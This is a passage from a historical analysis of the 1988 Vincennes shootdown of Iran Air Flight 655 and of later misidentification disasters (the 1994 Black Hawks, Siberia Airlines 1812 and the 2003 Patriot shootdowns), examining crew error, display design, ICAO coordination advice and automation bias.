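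ICAO found that only one call was specifically coded for the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the last call, from another American warship, USS Sides. It is the only call in Fogarty's timeline that included the code 6760, which the pilots had set and could have recognized. The Vincennes fired within about a minute of that call.

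At about 10:24 the pilots told controllers at Bandar Abbas, over an ordinary civil channel, that they were climbing through 12,000 feet. Anyone listening would have learned the flight's identity and that it was not descending, but ICAO found that the Vincennes had no means of hearing the conversation. Fogarty noted that American ships had so few suitable radios that they struggled to monitor the civil distress frequency and talk to civil controllers at the same time.

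The Navy had already had a warning about this on June 8, when USS Halyburton challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. The aircraft, which turned out to be a British Airways flight, obeyed the ship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologized. The incident showed that even when an airliner heard and obeyed a ship's call, the call could be dangerous if the ship had not consulted air traffic controllers.

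In March 1989, ICAO's Council passed a resolution urging all states to ensure "effective co-ordination of civil and military activities" and the proper identification of civil aircraft. The resolution, reproduced in *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), left governments to decide how a warship should do this.

### Why the crew reported a descent

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed aircraft data over the internal circuit, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. Three others supported him, although Crowe was not sure they had reached this conclusion independently. Lieutenant Commander Lustig, Rogers's air defense adviser, passed the reports on without checking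 the readout at his own console. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew and considered reliable.

Fogarty was puzzled enough to call in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain sequence of events unconsciously distort new information to fit it. By this explanation, the coordinator became convinced he was watching an F-14 when he heard about the military code. An F-14 that ignored warnings and kept coming was presumably attacking, and he perceived a dive because he expected an attacker to dive. Fogarty thought the coordinator had also taken on a leading role because he considered the officer running the air-defense team weak and inexperienced.

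The explanation is consistent with Liebhaber and Feher's later finding that air-defense crews tend to fit conflicting clues into the hypothesis they already hold. It also explains why nobody imagined anything that made the aircraft seem safer. But it was proposed afterward, without a recording of what the coordinator said. It is also easier to reinterpret an ambiguous clue than to misread a plain number, and the coordinator's screen showed a steadily rising altitude.

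Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility. The coordinator may have mixed up range and altitude, or read out only the range, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude. Memory probably added to the confusion afterward. One supervisor firmly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

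### The reused track number

Rogers gave Dotterway a different explanation in interviews in 1991 and 1992. It depends on how American and allied ships shared tracks over a data link. Each ship had its own block of four-digit numbers, so that everyone could refer to the same aircraft by the same number.

The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The Sides had also detected it and reported it over the link as 4131. Aegis matched both tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. The destroyer USS Spruance then happened to assign 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane over the Gulf of Oman, and a British warship passed that track on to the Vincennes.

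According to Rogers, when the airliner was near the 20-mile point, he asked what 4474 was doing because he did not know that the airliner's number had changed. In his account, an operator typed in 4474 and accurately read out the data for the wrong aircraft, the A-6, which was descending and speeding up.

The ship's tapes contain one piece of physical evidence for this. At 10:22 they recorded that an operator at a missile fire-control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. It was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. So the number had been reissued, and someone aboard the Vincennes looked at it during the critical minutes. Dotterway also plotted the recorded data and the crew's recollections, and found that the recorded altitudes and ranges fell almost exactly on a line once she removed that entry. This confirms that the entry belonged to a second aircraft, but it does not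 establish that anyone reported that aircraft's movements to the captain.

That part of the theory depends on the memory of Rogers, who had an obvious interest in it. The tape entry gives only one altitude, so it cannot show a descent, and the operator at that console left no published testimony about it. The timing is also a problem for the theory. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest, but the coordinator's reports of a descent began around that time and continued. The A-6 might explain why two operators remembered falling altitudes at 20 to 25 miles, but it does not easily explain the later reports, which included ranges that matched the airliner's.

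Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Rogers's theory concerns the old number, 4474, so Fogarty's finding does not refute it. The mix-up is possible given the evidence, which also revealed a hazard in the software, whether or not that hazard misled anyone that morning.

### Aegis did not identify the airliner

Recent writing on artificial intelligence often cites the Vincennes, and sometimes gets the central fact wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. It presents the case as algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine that is right. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, says the opposite, that Aegis misidentified the airliner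 as a military aircraft. An article published by the Stanley Center, a policy organization, repeats that version and adds that the crew trusted the system too much.

Aegis did neither. Crowe wrote in 1988 that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this was still a matter for human judgment. The radar could not show operators how large an aircraft was. People supplied every label in this case. One operator marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast, the identification supervisor announced an F-14, and another crew member typed "F-14" onto the display.

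Aegis supplied accurate data, including a civil code and a steady climb. These pointed to an airliner but did not prove it, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes and followed airways. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired. The crew trusted one another's spoken reports instead. The shootdown therefore clearly shows people failing to use good data from a machine, but it is a weak example of either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

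The workshop proceedings also include the claim that the commander of the Sides, Captain David Carlson, had correctly deduced that the plane was civilian but deferred to the more advanced ship. Fogarty, however, recorded that Carlson judged the aircraft no threat because of its path relative to his own ship, past experience, the absence of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason suggests he may still have thought it was an F-14. Carlson then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his crew recognized Flight 655 as a routine pilgrimage flight and recalled telling the ship's tactical officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

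### Crowe's defense

Crowe accepted that the crew had made mistakes but denied that these caused the shootdown. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He thought the reported descent was unlikely to have determined whether Rogers fired, since even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from where it was. In his view, Iran bore the main responsibility because it had started the gunfight and then let an airliner take off into it.

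Crowe's argument explains why a conscientious captain might fire. Rogers learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided, while he was fighting boats he considered the more immediate danger. The timing of the reported descent also gives Crowe some support. The coordinator recalled first reporting it when the airliner was about 11 miles away, and the airliner reached that distance only as Rogers was giving the order.

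Crist, who reviewed the same evidence two weeks before Crowe, gave more weight to the final report of a rapid descent. He thought it "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to Lustig for failing to check it. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation, and nobody was disciplined.

Crowe listed the problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount: the gunfight, an aircraft coming from a military airfield, its course toward the ship, the lack of identifying emissions, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. All of them would have been present even if the crew had read every number correctly. If the crew's mistakes made no difference, any airliner that took off from Bandar Abbas toward an American ship in a gunfight was in danger of being shot down, even by a crew that performed well. The fault would then lie largely in the rules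 and the lack of contact with civil controllers, which Crowe treated as background in his defense.

Fogarty's case against Iran is mixed. He found that the tower had not warned the airliner about the fighting. Iranian boats had been challenging merchant ships for hours, but the American warships had opened fire only four minutes before takeoff.

### The aggressive captain and the official story

Carlson, who became one of Rogers's best-known critics, and a 1992 Newsweek investigation both argued that Rogers had been too eager for a fight and that the government had then misled the public about what happened. Unlike Crowe's account, which takes the ship's situation for granted, theirs explains why a cruiser built to fight at long range was chasing small boats near the Iranian coast, under an airway, where an aircraft could reach it within minutes of takeoff.

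Some of Rogers's conduct does not fit the description. He asked for permission before engaging the boats and again before engaging the aircraft, and he let the aircraft come 10 miles closer than he had first intended. He said he had been ready to leave the boats alone until they turned toward his ships. His temperament also does not explain why other people gave him false information. A more cautious captain might have stayed out of the fight, but it is less certain that he would have held fire after hearing that an F-14 was diving at him.

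Critics of the official account have a stronger case about the ship's location than about the aircraft. The Pentagon's first statements, that the plane was descending and transmitting a military code, were wrong, but they matched the message the Vincennes sent that day, which gave the plane's altitude as 7,800 feet and falling. Within seven weeks, the Defense Department published the data that disproved those statements. The ship's radio warnings placed it in international waters, but Iran maintained that it was inside Iranian territorial waters, and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding also places it there. Fogarty's published opinions do not address the question.

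John Buche, an American diplomat who worked on the case, recalled a government in "full damage-control mode" in an interview in ADST's oral history collection *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). His remark describes the mood in Washington, but it doesn't establish whether the government was hiding facts or still trying to find them out.

### Iran's charge

Iran told the International Court of Justice that American warships had not misidentified the airliner. Its lawyers pointed to the airline timetable aboard the Vincennes and to the plane's civilian transponder code, normal climb and position in the airway. They also objected that ICAO's investigators had relied heavily on American data without being able to verify it, and that the published Fogarty report had hundreds of deletions.

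The objection about ICAO's sources is fair, but there is evidence besides the crew's later testimony that they believed the plane was an F-14. The Vincennes reported an F-14 to its superiors before firing and announced afterward that it had shot one down. Crew members on the Sides remembered hearing the F-14 report and a warning addressed to an Iranian fighter. If the Vincennes crew had known the plane was an airliner, they would have had to stage all this during a gunfight. The facts that Iran's lawyers collected are better evidence that the crew could have recognized the airliner than that they actually recognized it.

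ICAO's Council called the destruction accidental and attributed it to "events and errors in identification". Iran had asked it to condemn the United States and recognize an international crime, and the Council did neither. In Iran's legal case, its lawyers argued that a state must answer for such an act even when it calls it an accident, so the case did not depend entirely on proving intent. This argument resembles the reading of Article 3 bis under which an honest mistake is not a sufficient excuse. The two governments settled the case in 1996, before the court ruled.

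### A display without a trend

In *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, Ding argues that the designers of Aegis left the crew badly equipped for the decision they had to make. The contractor RCA was developing the system in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it, and lost the argument. Operators had to work out the trend by comparing two readings taken at different times. The large displays that the captain and his adviser watched did not show altitude at all.

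Ding blames this on a process in which the Navy had little say once the work was under way. Jaffe recalled that RCA wrote a specification and sent it to the Navy, whose officers came back for a single meeting of a few hours. Testing did not make up for the Navy's limited role. Government auditors reported three weeks after the shootdown that the tests had been unrealistic, and crews could guess roughly when and from where the simulated attackers would come. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in Fogarty's 153-page report and none to RCA.

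This account connects several faults that otherwise look like bad luck. The range gate did not follow the selected track, the system changed track numbers without an alert, and an operator could not see a climb at a glance. Ding doubts that scenario fulfillment is needed to explain the errors, and thinks too much information on awkward displays is a more likely cause. Crowe came close to conceding part of this when he recommended redesigning the displays to help with rapid decisions and suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

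The main evidence against Ding's account is that the right number was available. Crist wrote that a quick look at the readout in front of Lustig would have shown that the altitude was increasing. That is slightly too strong, since one number cannot show a trend, but a reading of 12,000 feet should have cast doubt on a report that the plane was diving. Lustig did not look at the readout, so a better display would not have helped him. The ship also had staffing problems that had little to do with RCA. Rogers had moved responsibility for air defense to Lustig, who also had to relay reports by radio to headquarters, and the officer left at the usual air-defense console was too inexperienced to serve as a second check.

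Jaffe also gave his account from memory, long afterward, and the display he wanted would have clarified only one of the clues. If the screen had clearly shown the climb, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that did not answer his calls and that his crew had labeled an F-14. He would have had one good reason to doubt the label and perhaps 20 seconds to act on it.

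## What changed after 1988, and two failures that followed

Defense Secretary Carlucci approved the Fogarty report on August 19, 1988, and sent it to the Navy "for appropriate action", without a deadline. Fogarty, Crist and Crowe had made more than a dozen recommendations, which the Department of Defense published with the report. Most were about what crews could see, how they divided the work, and what they practiced for. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, so a captain who heard the same reports in the same place would still be allowed to fire.

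| Recommendation in 1988 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Study how stress affects crews on complex warships (Fogarty, Crist) | The Navy ran a research program through the 1990s |
| Show altitude on the large displays (Fogarty) and whether an aircraft is climbing or descending (Crowe) | Researchers built a prototype with a trend arrow; what the ships' large displays now show is unclear |
| Redesign the Aegis displays for rapid decisions (Crowe) | Aegis ships later received new large displays |
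| Make the IFF range gate follow the selected track (Fogarty) | Unclear |
| Strengthen the air-defense coordinator's post and relieve the captain's adviser of radio duty (Fogarty) | Addressed to the Vincennes alone; result unclear |
| Add simulated airliners to missile exercises and write a fleetwide guide to identification (Fogarty) | Researchers trained teams on ambiguous traffic in simulators; live exercises unclear |
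| Brief arriving crews on airline traffic and keep in touch with civil controllers (Fogarty) | ICAO published similar advice in 1990; the Navy's own practice is unclear |
| Include the aircraft's transponder code in radio warnings (Fogarty) | Crist rejected the wording; ICAO recommended something similar in 1990 |

The research program is better documented than the changes to equipment inside Aegis, because the researchers published papers. Navy engineers experimented with adding commercial air corridors and territorial boundaries to later displays, and a second generation of large screens went to sea on cruisers and destroyers. But a new screen does not necessarily show whether an aircraft is climbing. Around 2002 Winters, a human factors engineer supporting the Navy's surface warfare center at Dahlgren, was still comparing ways to present altitude. Three-dimensional displays did not help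 people estimate it, but putting more relevant information inside each aircraft's symbol improved response times by 40% to 60% in two tasks.

Crist also rejected Fogarty's proposal to tell Iran that American forces would treat aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran as harmless only above 25,000 feet. He said ICAO was already handling the matter. The proposal would have put most of the burden on the airlines. Flight 655 was climbing to only 14,000 feet on its short trip to Dubai, so it would still have been suspect unless it had first climbed above 25,000 feet over land.

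Fogarty noted that the ships had too few suitable radios, but he recommended only better briefings and continued liaison, not installing more radios. These were modest measures, given his blunt statement elsewhere in the report that naval weapons could reach further, and often react more quickly, than the sensors could evaluate a target.

### A display for captains under stress

Researchers in the Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program began by watching experienced crews handle simulated missions near a coast with their existing equipment.

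*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes some familiar mistakes by the crews. They forgot or confused track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first judgment of a threat through a whole scenario, regardless of new information.

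These errors resemble the ones aboard the Vincennes, but they happened in a laboratory rather than in combat. The Navy's explanation for the shootdown relied heavily on combat stress, whereas Dotterway thought stress mattered less than the lack of any feedback to tell the crew they were confusing two aircraft. The laboratory tests don't settle how much stress matters, since the teams were under time pressure, which Morrison and colleagues thought made their biases worse. Still, if capable crews make such errors in a simulator, teaching them to stay calm won't be enough, and something in the displays or procedures has to catch the errors.

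The researchers found that in 87% of the exchanges in which teams assessed a situation, they matched what they saw to something they had seen before. In another 12%, the teams built a story to explain facts that didn't fit together. The prototype display supported both methods. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path when an officer selected the aircraft. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions needed to accept it, such as that the aircraft was carrying a weapon. On the Vincennes, such a panel could have listed the civil code, the steady climb and the absence of fighter radar as evidence against the F-14 label. The system offered its own assessment of each track, but the designers left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

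A refined version also had the arrow that Jaffe had wanted in the 1970s, showing whether altitude was rising, steady or falling. The arrow is useful because altitude alone often doesn't show whether an aircraft is a threat. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that crews generally see an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft of all kinds fly in between. Flight 655 was in that middle band for about the last two minutes before the Vincennes fired.

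Eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, tested an earlier version in a simulator. Each team ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype alongside its usual displays and two with only the usual displays. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition.

With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the tracks that five independent experts considered critical, early in a scenario and midway through. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the important tracks had become obvious by then. Teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time reading basic sensor data to one another. They issued about the same number of warnings with or without the prototype. The officers were looking at the prototype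 in 66% of checks made every minute, and they rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

These results are encouraging, but they are more relevant to preventing another Stark, whose crew did not act soon enough against a real attacker, than another Vincennes. The experiment did not measure mistaken shots at harmless aircraft. The only evidence on that point is the opinion of the officers, who rated the panel of evidence for and against highly as a way to avoid firing on friends and neutrals. The experiment also could not separate the effect of one panel from another, so it does not show how much a trend arrow would help by itself.

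In June 1999, eleven years after the shootdown, the display was still a standalone prototype, according to Johnston, Paris and Smith in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. They were running a final experiment to compare teams that had both the display and new training with teams that had neither. The prototype ran alongside a training simulator but exchanged no data with it, and role players had to smooth over any discrepancies between the two.

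The training got further, and the Navy refined one method, Team Dimensional Training, for instructors aboard ships. In this method, a crew reviews its information exchange, communication, leadership and mutual support after each exercise. The workshop took half an hour and needed a videotape, a booklet and an instructor, so it was much easier to spread through a fleet than a change to combat system software. It also addressed a weakness on the Vincennes, where officers passed on a wrong report because they trusted the person who made it.

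### ICAO's 1990 manual

On July 14, 1988, less than two weeks after the shootdown, ICAO's Council told its staff to investigate, arrange better coordination between civil flights and military forces in the Gulf, and improve the routes there, according to ICAO. In March 1989 it endorsed the Air Navigation Commission's conclusions on the investigators' safety recommendations. Iran had wanted a condemnation and was dissatisfied. The Los Angeles Times quoted Mahmoud Hajighasemali as warning that the decision was "only paving the way" for more such violence.

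The Commission thought that binding rules could not specify the right steps for every military hazard, so it asked for a manual. ICAO's staff wrote one with civil and military experts from seven countries and three international organizations. ICAO published it in 1990 as Doc 9554, the *Manual Concerning Safety Measures Relating to Military Activities* that could endanger civil flights. The manual is advisory, but it expands on binding rules in Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, which require air traffic authorities to cooperate closely with the military.

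Under this advice, a military planning a hazardous activity should first send the responsible air traffic authority the place, heights, dates and times. The two then agree on how to keep airliners clear, preferably by choosing a place away from their routes, and on a direct voice link in case the activity has to stop. The air traffic authority arranges a public notice, normally at least seven days ahead. If airliners will still fly nearby, controllers should give the military unit their flight plans, transponder codes and actual takeoff times.

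Several parts of the manual correspond closely to what had gone wrong in the Gulf.

| Problem in 1988 | ICAO's advice in 1990 |
|---|---|
| The crew doubted a flight that was 27 minutes late | Controllers should report significantly late departures, and military units should know that timetables give the time an aircraft leaves the terminal |
| The captain thought the airliner was too far from the center of its airway | Military staff should know the routes and their dimensions |
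| The Vincennes could not hear the pilots talking to controllers | Units that monitor civil channels need suitable radios and people assigned to listen |
| Radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant | Warnings should include the call sign, the transponder code or a position meaningful to the pilot |
| An airliner obeyed a warship and nearly hit another aircraft | Warnings should go through air traffic control except in a genuine emergency |

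An officer who had followed this advice would probably have learned of Flight 655's takeoff within a minute or two. But the advice depends on cooperation, which is hardest to get during a war. Iran's controllers would have had to share flight data with the American warships that were fighting Iranian boats. ICAO urged governments to keep coordinating during diplomatic disagreements, through another country's air traffic authority or an ICAO office if necessary. It also acknowledged that a sudden outbreak of fighting could make normal coordination impossible.

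In that case, controllers, airlines and pilots have to judge the danger from whatever information they have. ICAO says the states whose forces are fighting should initiate coordination. If they don't, the state that provides air traffic services must still assess the hazard and decide whether civil flights should avoid the area. So the duty to protect airliners can fall on people who don't know where the missiles are.

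ICAO asked governments to show the manual to all the civil and military personnel it might concern, but missile crews may never have read it. ICAO still sells the first edition, and a 2026 ICAO presentation quotes the same Annex 11 requirements under new paragraph numbers. Sierra Leone's civil aviation authority (SLCAA) reused the manual's title 31 years later for a circular, *Safety Measures Relating to Military Activities Potentially Hazardous to Civil Aircraft Operations* (2021). The circular is evidence that a civil regulator adopted the advice, but it tells us little about what an air defense crew would do.

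### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that the United States and its allies had set up after the 1991 Gulf War to protect the Kurds. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff to a meeting.

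This was friendly fire and involved no airliner, but it is a useful test because conditions were much better than on the Vincennes. It happened in daylight, nobody was under attack, and an American AWACS radar plane was there to control the traffic. The pilots could also fly up and look, and Fogarty had called visual identification the only positive way to distinguish friendly or commercial aircraft from potentially hostile ones.

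The electronic checks failed first. The helicopters' transponders were set to a military code for flights over Turkey. Aircraft were supposed to switch to a different code when they entered Iraq, but nobody had told the Army crews about it. When the lead F-15 pilot sent the encrypted Mode 4 query, he briefly got a friendly reply and then nothing, for reasons investigators never established. The wrong code and the lost reply gave the pilots two apparent reasons for suspicion.

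People who knew about the helicopters were within radio range. The Black Hawk crews had checked in with the AWACS plane, but they stayed on the frequency of the controller who handled flights heading into the zone, while the fighters were talking to a different controller. The helicopters' radios also could not follow the frequency-hopping system that the fighters used to resist jamming. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, his controller replied that he saw nothing there on his screen. After a second report, the controller saw radar returns in that location, but nobody on the AWACS plane told the pilots that the contacts might be American.

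The daily flight schedule misled the pilots too. It showed their F-15s as the first aircraft into the zone, and a standing rule barred others from entering until fighters had searched it. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at high speed and took them for Soviet-built Hinds, which Iraq operated. Like Hinds, the Black Hawks had stub wings, which held external fuel tanks. His wingman reported seeing two helicopters without identifying their type, but the leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

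In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organizations, explained the case as a result of practical drift, in which people gradually move away from written procedures. Planners write strict rules for situations in which many units have to work closely together. On most days the units hardly affect one another, and each finds that some rules get in the way of its job. It adapts them, nothing bad happens, and the adaptation becomes normal. Then one day the units do depend on each other, and each acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

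The rule that fighters enter first is a good example. Army helicopters had often gone in early because their work with Kurdish communities required it, and the people who worked with them knew this. The fighter pilots still relied on the rule, and AWACS crews had come to treat the low-flying helicopters as largely outside their responsibility. Each group's behavior made some sense on its own terms, so inspectors looking at one unit at a time could easily have missed the danger.

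Practical drift explains why so many safeguards failed together, but it can make the shootdown sound more inevitable than it was. The pilots had no urgent reason to fire, because the two helicopters were flying low and slow and did not threaten them. They could easily have made another pass. The theory is also much easier to apply after an accident than before, because nearly every large organization departs from its written procedures somewhere, usually without killing anyone. To use it as a warning, people have to look for particular assumptions that one unit makes about another, such as the assumption that no other aircraft will enter the area before the first fighters.

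The reforms after the Vincennes could have done little here, because TADMUS was designing displays for naval officers and Doc 9554 concerned civil aircraft. But a report the Pentagon had published contained the broader lesson that a crew needs contact with whoever knows what is flying. Six years later, two U.S. military services in the same operation lacked a dependable way to apply it.

### A missile that flew past its target

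On October 4, 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev Tu-154, was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk with 78 people aboard while Ukraine's military held an air defense exercise in Crimea. The plane exploded over the Black Sea, more than 200 kilometers from the launch site, and everyone aboard died.

The exercise included the S-200, a Soviet-designed long-range missile system. Its missile carries a receiver but no radar transmitter. A radar on the ground illuminates the target, and the missile steers toward the reflection, a method called semi-active homing. The beam continues past the target and widens, so a beam one degree across is about 1 kilometer wide at a distance of 60 kilometers and more than 4 kilometers wide at 250. Any other large aircraft in the beam will also reflect it. An S-200 radar can transmit a continuous wave, which works well for telling aircraft apart by speed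 but does not by itself measure their distance.

The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that an S-200 missile had destroyed the plane. The investigators said a missile from an S-300 system had already hit the target drone. The S-200 missile should have destroyed itself when it lost the target. Instead it picked up the reflection from the airliner, far behind the drone, and exploded about 15 meters above the plane.

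Nobody recovered the flight recorders, which lay under some 2,000 meters of water, so investigators relied on the wreckage and on metal pellets that matched an S-200 warhead. American officials had said soon after the crash that satellites had detected a missile. Russian and Ukrainian officials at first dismissed the idea, and Ukraine's military said its missiles could not have reached the airliner. Within about ten days, Ukraine's government accepted that one probably had, though it later contested liability in court.

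The crew in Crimea intended to hit only a drone, and no one judged the Tu-154 to be hostile, but the missile's receiver could not distinguish an airliner from a drone. Better displays for judging an unknown aircraft would have helped only if they also warned the crew that an airliner was behind the target. Airliners could be protected only by keeping them out of the missile's reach or by holding fire while one was there.

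ICAO's Doc 9554 listed practice firing of surface-to-air missiles among its first examples of activities that a military should coordinate with air traffic authorities to avoid hazards to civil aircraft. Ukraine had closed an area for the exercise, but the missile could fly well beyond the area's boundary, and the airliner was outside it on an open international route. The closure therefore didn't remove the hazard. ICAO had also recommended a direct link between controllers and the firing unit so that an activity could be stopped in an emergency, but nobody stopped the firing when the airliner flew into the line of fire beyond the drone.

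The manual's advice on the size of the closed area was also incomplete. ICAO advised making the area as small as the activity allowed, to limit disruption to airlines, but did not say that it must cover everywhere a missile could go if it missed or lost its target. A planner who thought only about where the missile was supposed to go could follow this advice and still leave an airway exposed. A safe area for the S-200 would have had to extend hundreds of kilometers along the line of fire, which would have been difficult to arrange over the Black Sea.

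Ukraine chose a simpler remedy and stopped test-firing the S-300, the Buk and similar systems for about seven years.

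## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the research on trusting machines

The Vincennes crew mislabeled an aircraft even though their computer had accurate data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers in the US Army's Patriot missile system made the mistakes, and their operators did not catch them. Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on the night of March 22 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing all three airmen aboard the two jets. Neither aircraft was an airliner, but the shootdowns have become standard examples of automation bias.

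According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. In both shootdowns the computer reported an incoming missile, so the crews did not think they were deciding whether to fire on an aircraft.

### The Tornado

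The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just started to descend when the missile hit it, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply, and the crew fired.

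Patriot's computer recognized missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many kinds available worldwide, and a jet descending toward its base fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew's training also concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms, and the Army taught crews to fire early and trust the system. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have relabeled it as its flight path changed.

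The Tornado didn't answer the IFF query because its equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem either. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. Pilots had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but this crew thought theirs was working.

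The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. The codes would have made a difference only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, which a complete power failure would have prevented.

The crew might also have recognized the Tornado by asking someone who knew what was flying. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought that with a fuller picture, they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Defense Science Board found that the problem was widespread. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because the links and software needed to share and match tracks between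 Patriot, AWACS planes and Aegis ships did not exist.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and that its officials blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes, along with the computer's criteria, the training, the battery's isolation and a return route set without regard to where the Patriots were. The British findings are more useful to another military because a better power supply would have saved this Tornado but left the same criteria and rules in place for the next friendly aircraft with a silent IFF.

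### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. Units therefore put their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking missiles, but it could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready.

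On April 2 the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer type of missile that carries its own seeker. It searched for a ballistic missile but hit the F/A-18 of Nathan White, a Navy pilot.

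American doctrine treats preparing to fire and firing as separate permissions. The standby arrangement, which looked like an extra safeguard, merged the two in automatic mode, so an order to prepare was also an order to shoot. Commanders had added this human decision without making sure that the person making it knew its effect.

Accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, as did Hawley in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). In Hawley's later account, the missile track was false from the start and the F/A-18 happened to be in the wrong place. Tighter criteria might keep a computer from mistaking a jet for a missile, but they would do less to prevent interference from creating a false track. In the later account, the case resembles the Siberia Airlines disaster of 2001,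 in which a missile also hit an aircraft that nobody had aimed at.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that the military took more than 20 months to release its report on the case because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings.

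### Warnings the Army already had

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. But with 41,000 coalition flights, the risk of a Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft on any one flight was only about one in 20,000.

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. Very little except warheads would have been at that altitude, and in a nuclear war a mistaken launch would have mattered little. Patriot worked lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and other clutter. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning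 it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

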